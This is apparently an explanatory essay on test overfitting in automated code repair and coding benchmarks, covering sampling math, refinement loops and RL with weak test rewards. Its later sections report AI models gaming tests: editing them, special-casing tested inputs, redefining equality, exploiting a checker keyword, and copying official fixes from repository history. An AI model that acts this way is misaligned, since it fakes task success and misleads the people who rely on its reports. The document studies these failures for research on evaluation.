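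This requirement, like the colon task's instruction to use a regular expression, concerns how the program works, not what it outputs. There is a fairly good case for including it in the specification, because the task was to use the function for every warning. Other criteria may reflect one maintainer's taste. METR's maintainers rejected 32% of patches that their own projects had once accepted, so two maintainers of the same project could well write different blockers.

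Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has 43% more blockers and puts more emphasis on thoroughness. In one kind of task, the prompt reports a bug in one part of the code, and the model has to fix it and also find and fix the same bug in a similar part nearby. Many developers would expect both fixes, but a test written only for the reported bug would pass even if the second bug remained.

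All eight models that Cognition compared scored lower on the new version than on its predecessor, but the size of the drop varied widely. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, and Kimi K3 from 44.2% to 17.7%. The new version's tasks are also larger and come from more projects, so the stricter criteria are only one possible cause.

While preparing the new version, Cognition audited the reference solutions as well as the criteria, and often found mishandled edge cases in code that the projects had merged. The reference solution now differs from the developers' change in 80% of the tasks. One of Cognition's agents also found a security vulnerability in a project's code, which the company reported to the maintainers.

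## Repair loops that use the tests they must pass

SWE-bench and its successors keep their tests hidden while a system works on a task. Many repair systems therefore run other tests, often ones that a language model wrote from the issue, and keep editing or sampling until those pass. GenProg also searched until its tests passed, and Smith and colleagues needed a second test suite to measure how often its patches overfitted. Such a loop discards each program that fails and tries again until one passes, either because it is correct or because the tests miss its mistakes.

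### Why more attempts don't lower the share of wrong repairs

Suppose that each attempt has probability $p$ of producing a correct program that passes and probability $q$ of producing a wrong program that passes. The system stops at the first pass, or after $n$ attempts. To accept a wrong program on attempt $k$, it must fail $k-1$ times and then produce a wrong program that passes. Adding up these probabilities gives the chance of ending with a wrong program:

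$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} (1-p-q)^{k-1} q = \frac{q}{p+q}\left[1-(1-p-q)^n\right].$$

The part in square brackets is the chance of accepting any program at all. Dividing by it leaves the wrong share of accepted programs, which doesn't depend on $n$:

$$\frac{q}{p+q}.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $q = 0.02$, two-thirds of the accepted programs are wrong, however many attempts the system makes:

| Attempts allowed | Tasks that appear solved | Tasks actually solved | Tasks with a wrong program accepted |
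|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 20 | 45.6% | 15.2% | 30.4% |
| 100 | 95.2% | 31.7% | 63.5% |

More attempts solve more tasks, but the gap between the apparent and actual success rates grows. Even unlimited attempts can't solve more than $p/(p+q)$ of the tasks, which is a third here. Better tests raise that limit. If new tests caught three-quarters of the wrong programs that now pass, $q$ would fall to 0.005 and the limit would rise to two-thirds.

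This calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that $p$ and $q$ are the same for every attempt and task. Correct programs that fail the tests don't count towards $p$, so overly strict tests also increase the wrong share. If $p$ and $q$ change from one attempt to the next, the wrong share is an average of $q/(p+q)$ over the attempts, weighted by how often the system accepts a program on each attempt.

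### Repeated sampling on HumanEval and MBPP

Because real tasks differ in difficulty, the share of accepted programs that are wrong rises with the number of attempts. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, first released as *Inference Scaling fLaws*. They sampled at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, then used the extended tests from HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to check which of those were correct.

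Their figures for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval show why the share of wrong programs rises. They call a task easy if the model solves it in at least half of its attempts. The original tests accept about a quarter of the model's wrong programs.

| Tasks | Share of tasks | Correct on one attempt | Wrong but passing on one attempt | Wrong share of accepted programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 58% | 87% | 3% | 4% |
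| Hard | 42% | 13% | 22% | 63% |

The last two columns follow from the others. With one attempt per task, most accepted programs are for easy tasks, and 16% of all accepted programs are wrong. Later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, because the easy ones have already passed. Hard tasks therefore make up more of the accepted programs, and the wrong share reaches 28% with unlimited attempts. The formula still holds within each group.

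More attempts can therefore do more harm than good. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and each accepted wrong program a penalty of 4, and did not count computing time. For all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, the best limit was five attempts or fewer. In their theoretical model, with a penalty of 10, almost none of the language models were worth using.

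Weaker models' programs were also more often wrong when they passed the tests, so some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. The same limit applies to any pair of models where the stronger one's success rate on a single attempt exceeds the weaker one's $p/(p+q)$.

The wrong programs contained ordinary mistakes. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list, and a model wrote this:

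```python
def get_positive(l):
    return [int(item) for item in l if item > 0]
```

The function turned 2.5 into 2, but the original tests contained only whole numbers. Another program sorted number words such as "three one three" and dropped the repeated word.

### Refining patches against a generated test

Repeated sampling starts afresh each time, whereas many repair systems show the model why its last patch failed. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, studied this kind of loop on 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified:

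1. Agentless, an existing repair system, writes a patch.
2. e-Otter++, a test generator, writes a test from the issue and the original code.
3. If the test fails on the original code and passes with the patch, the process stops.
4. Otherwise, a language model reads the test results and decides whether to change the patch or the test. Another prompt produces the change.
5. The system keeps the new patch and test if they score higher than the old pair, and goes back to step 3. It makes up to 15 rounds of changes.

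A patch-test pair gets a third of a point if the test fails on the original code and another third if the test passes with the patch. The last third depends on how many of the changed lines the test executes. The score does not measure whether the test matches the issue.

The researchers then ran the benchmark's hidden tests and the relevant existing tests. A patch overfitted if it passed the generated test but failed any of these.

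| Model | When the patch passed the generated test | Patches | Overfitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Before refinement | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Only after refinement | 22 | 14 (63.6%) |
| GPT-4o | Before refinement | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o | Only after refinement | 22 | 13 (59.1%) |

Refinement therefore raised the overall overfitting rate from 21.8% to 25.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 33.0% to 35.9% for GPT-4o. It also solved few additional tasks. Of Claude's 8 refined patches that passed the hidden tests, one had already passed them before refinement. Refinement broke two other patches that had been correct, so Claude's net gain was 5 tasks out of 449.

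The jump from 21.8% to 63.6% doesn't show that refinement causes most of the overfitting. Only tasks whose first patch had failed went through the loop, and these were probably harder, as in repeated sampling. Some of the generated tests may also have required the wrong behaviour, in which case only a wrong patch could pass. Ahmed and colleagues did not separate faults in the tests from faults in the patches.

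In one of their examples, Django's admin site displayed a read-only JSON value in Python's format, `{'foo': 'bar'}`, instead of as JSON, `{"foo": "bar"}`. The generated test checked only this value. The first patch failed, and refinement replaced it with this code:

```python
try:
    return json.dumps(value)
except (TypeError, ValueError):
    return empty_value_display
```

The hidden test also includes `{('a', 'b'): 'c'}`, which JSON can't represent because JSON keys must be strings. The test requires Django to display this value in Python's format, but the refined patch displays the placeholder for an empty field. The unrepaired program already displayed such values in Python's format, so the patch apparently introduced a regression.

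### Hiding the test, and revealing the benchmark's own

Hiding the test from the model might reduce overfitting. Ahmed and colleagues showed the model only whether the test had passed, first with extra hints about the code and then without them.

| What the model saw | Claude: patches that passed after refinement | Overfitted | GPT-4o: patches that passed after refinement | Overfitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
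| Test and hints | 22 | 14 | 22 | 13 |
| Hints only | 18 | 13 | 17 | 12 |
| Neither | 14 | 8 | 16 | 11 |

Hiding the test reduced the number of patches that passed, but in every case more than half of the passing patches still overfitted. The formula predicts this if hiding the test makes correct and wrong passes rarer by similar amounts. The loop still used the test to decide when to stop. With so few patches, the differences between the rows could easily be due to chance.

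The researchers also replaced the generated test with the benchmark's own hidden tests and showed those to the models. Of the 223 Claude patches that passed, 13 (5.8%) broke other behaviour that existing tests check. For GPT-4o, it was 22 of 194 (11.3%). These rates are much lower partly because the loop had used the hidden tests, so they could no longer catch overfitting, and the remaining check covered only existing behaviour.

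The gain in solved tasks is unclear because the paper's text gives an increase from 229 to 243 for Claude, while its table lists only 210 solved tasks.

Both models are now well behind the leading ones. The closest newer figure comes from *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, the November 2026 audit of SWE-Gym. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from 2026, made eight attempts at each task without seeing the tests. The audit classed 26.1% of its 1,854 distinct passing patches as wrong because two language models judged them incorrect and a test program demonstrated a regression. It left another 37.3% unresolved. Two of the researchers checked 15 of the patches classed as wrong; one agreed with 10 of the verdicts and the other with 12. Because this experiment had no refinement loop, its 26.1% is comparable to Claude's 21.8% before refinement, not to the 63.6% after it.

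### When training rewards wrong programs

Unlike the loops described so far, reinforcement learning changes the model, and it can make wrong programs more likely if they pass the tests. The Chain-of-Edits reward, for example, was as high for replacing only spaces as for a complete repair. But training on such a reward also makes correct programs more likely. If both kinds become more likely in the same proportion, $q/(p+q)$ stays the same.

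Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested this on MBPP. One set of models trained with the original tests as the reward, about three per task, and the other set trained with about 105 extra tests per task from MBPP+. Everything else was the same, including the 250 training tasks. The main experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder and repeated each kind of training five times.

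Training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests. Zhang then used the extra tests to score both sets of models on new tasks. Both sets had improved, and the models trained on the extra tests were ahead by only 0.20 points, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Weak tests therefore made training look more successful than it was, but did not detectably reduce the models' ability.

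Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and confirmed that 1,342 (48%) were wrong. Many of the others had failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs or time limits.

The share of rewarded programs that were wrong didn't grow during training, and most of the mistakes were ones the untrained models already made. On 9 of the 11 tasks or groups of tasks that Zhang checked, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' passing programs as among the trained models'. This means the problem can be predicted before training. Zhang took 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The results closely tracked where training later rewarded wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

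The experiments covered only small models and short training runs. Wrong rewards can do far more damage, as Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, showed with models learning to add and subtract decimal numbers. Their checker deliberately accepted some wrong answers:

| What the checker wrongly accepted | Effect on correct answers |
|---|---|
| Answers close to the right one | Improvement stopped early |
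| Any answer containing "Certainly" | Improvement stopped early |
| Any answer containing "python" | Accuracy collapsed to nearly zero |

In the last case, the model learned to write Python-like code with an invented result. Randomly flipping rewards at moderate rates only slowed training. Egashira and colleagues found that the checker's initial error rate didn't predict the outcome, because a rare error can become common if the model learns to trigger it.

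A coverage gap is also systematic, because the same wrong program passes every time. But the arithmetic checker had one loophole that worked on every question, and a gap in MBPP usually helps on only one task. This may be why Zhang found no comparable damage. A trick that works on many tasks, such as deleting any code that raises an error, might have an effect closer to that of the word "python".

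### What better tests changed

The evidence from larger repair tasks is mixed. Liu, Wang and colleagues (*Arctic-SWE*, 2026) had an AI agent write plausible but wrong patches for 17,861 repository tasks. In 5,351 of these tasks, a wrong patch passed all the tests. They strengthened the test suites for most of these 5,351 tasks and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 4,889 of the tasks, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones.

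With the stronger tests, the model solved 59.1% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks after 200 training steps, whereas it never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps with the original tests. But progress on the training tasks seemed slower with the stronger tests. By step 250, all eight attempts passed on 29.0% of the training tasks, compared with 40.9% for the original tests, though much of the apparent progress with the original tests was probably false.

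The SWE-Gym audit found no such benefit from adding tests against wrong patches to 143 of 512 training tasks. It compared three training runs with and without the new tests. With them, the reward on those 143 tasks fell by about 13 points, but scores on new tasks changed by −0.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and +1.1 on SWE-bench Pro, well within the variation between runs. The new tests caught only a quarter of the wrong patches that had passed the original tests, so most of the wrong rewards remained.

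*Arctic-SWE* strengthened the tests for every task in its comparison, which could explain its larger effect, but the comparison appears to rest on one run of each kind. Neither experiment shows whether the trained models wrote fewer wrong patches that pass, because both were scored with the benchmarks' own tests.

Wrong rejections had a clearer effect in the SWE-Gym audit. Removing or repairing tasks whose tests rejected correct fixes raised scores by 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 on SWE-bench Pro. Dropping the tasks that the untrained model never solved brought no such gain. That filter removes many faulty tasks, but mostly ones on which every attempt failed, and these contribute almost nothing to training. It keeps tasks where a few attempts pass by chance because they match a detail missing from the issue.

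For competitive programming, *CodeContests-O* (2026) reports a large gain from better tests. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 27.10% of problems in the LiveCodeBench benchmark after training with the original CodeContests tests and 34.57% after training with the new ones. But two other collections with improved tests, the smallest version of CodeContests+ and HardTests, did slightly worse than the original, at 26.52% and 26.54%. The papers that introduced them, *CodeContests+* (2025) and *HARDTESTGEN* (2025), both found that better tests improved training. HardTests has its own set of programming problems, so the tests may not explain its result.

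New tests can introduce errors. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes a generated suite that caught a wrong program but used such slow inputs that most correct programs ran out of time. Other suites required programs to handle inputs outside the specification. The researchers therefore ran generated tests on programs known to be correct and removed some of the tests that rejected too many of them. In the notation above, a suite like the slow one lowers both $p$ and $q$, and can raise the wrong share.

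### Accidental gaps and deliberate manipulation

A wrong program can pass because the tests miss an ordinary mistake. It can also pass because the model exploited the tests, for example by editing them or writing code that recognises their inputs, which is usually called reward hacking. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, makes a similar distinction between errors that arise passively from weak tests and an agent's active use of leaked information.

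*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures test manipulation by changing tests to contradict the task description. A program that follows the description then fails, so every program that passes violates the specification. In one version with tasks from SWE-bench, where a single expected value was wrong, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time, even though its prompt told it to stop and report faulty tests instead of trying to pass them.

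Some models edited the tests, and others wrote special cases for the tested inputs or redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded. On another version, allowing repeated submissions with feedback raised the average pass rate across models from 33% to 38%. Hiding the tests reduced the pass rate to almost zero.

How to interpret such results depends on the prompt. Nothing in the MBPP task about an integer's factors indicated that the description took priority over the tests, whereas Zhong and colleagues explicitly gave the description priority.

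The final program sometimes gives manipulation away. The function that returned true for the Woodall number 383 and false for everything else clearly depended on its tests. A function that omits commas does not reveal whether the model overlooked them or noticed that no test required them. Several kinds of evidence can help:

- **What the model could see.** If it had no access to the tests, it could not have written code to fit them, though it may remember them from training.
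- **What it did.** A log of commands and edits shows whether it changed the tests, searched for expected outputs or looked up the official fix.
- **What it does with other tests.** If the same mistake appears when the tests are hidden, the tests didn't cause it. If the mistake disappears when a visible test covers the missing requirement, the model can do the task and was probably relying on the tests to define it.
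- **What it did before training.** If the untrained model made the same mistake just as often, training on the tests did not teach it, as Zhang found for most of the mistakes on MBPP.

The Qwen Team used logs to detect and penalise suspicious actions during training. On three SWE-bench variants, the share of attempts that passed after a flagged action fell from 28.57% without this monitoring to 0.56% with it. The share that passed without a flagged action rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. Because the same kind of monitor was used for both training and measurement, these figures could leave out shortcuts that it doesn't detect.

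A flagged patch may still be correct. In 17 of 60 trials on SWE-bench Pro, *Arctic-SWE* found that an agent had identified the official fix in the project's stored history. An agent that copies this fix hasn't solved the task itself, but its program may fully meet the specification. Removing the later history can prevent this kind of cheating, which better tests can't catch.

In the colon repair, the model didn't change the tests or write code for particular inputs, so an ordinary omission is the simplest explanation. But the model had seen the tests, and Rainone and colleagues don't report what it would have written without them or if one of them had contained a comma.
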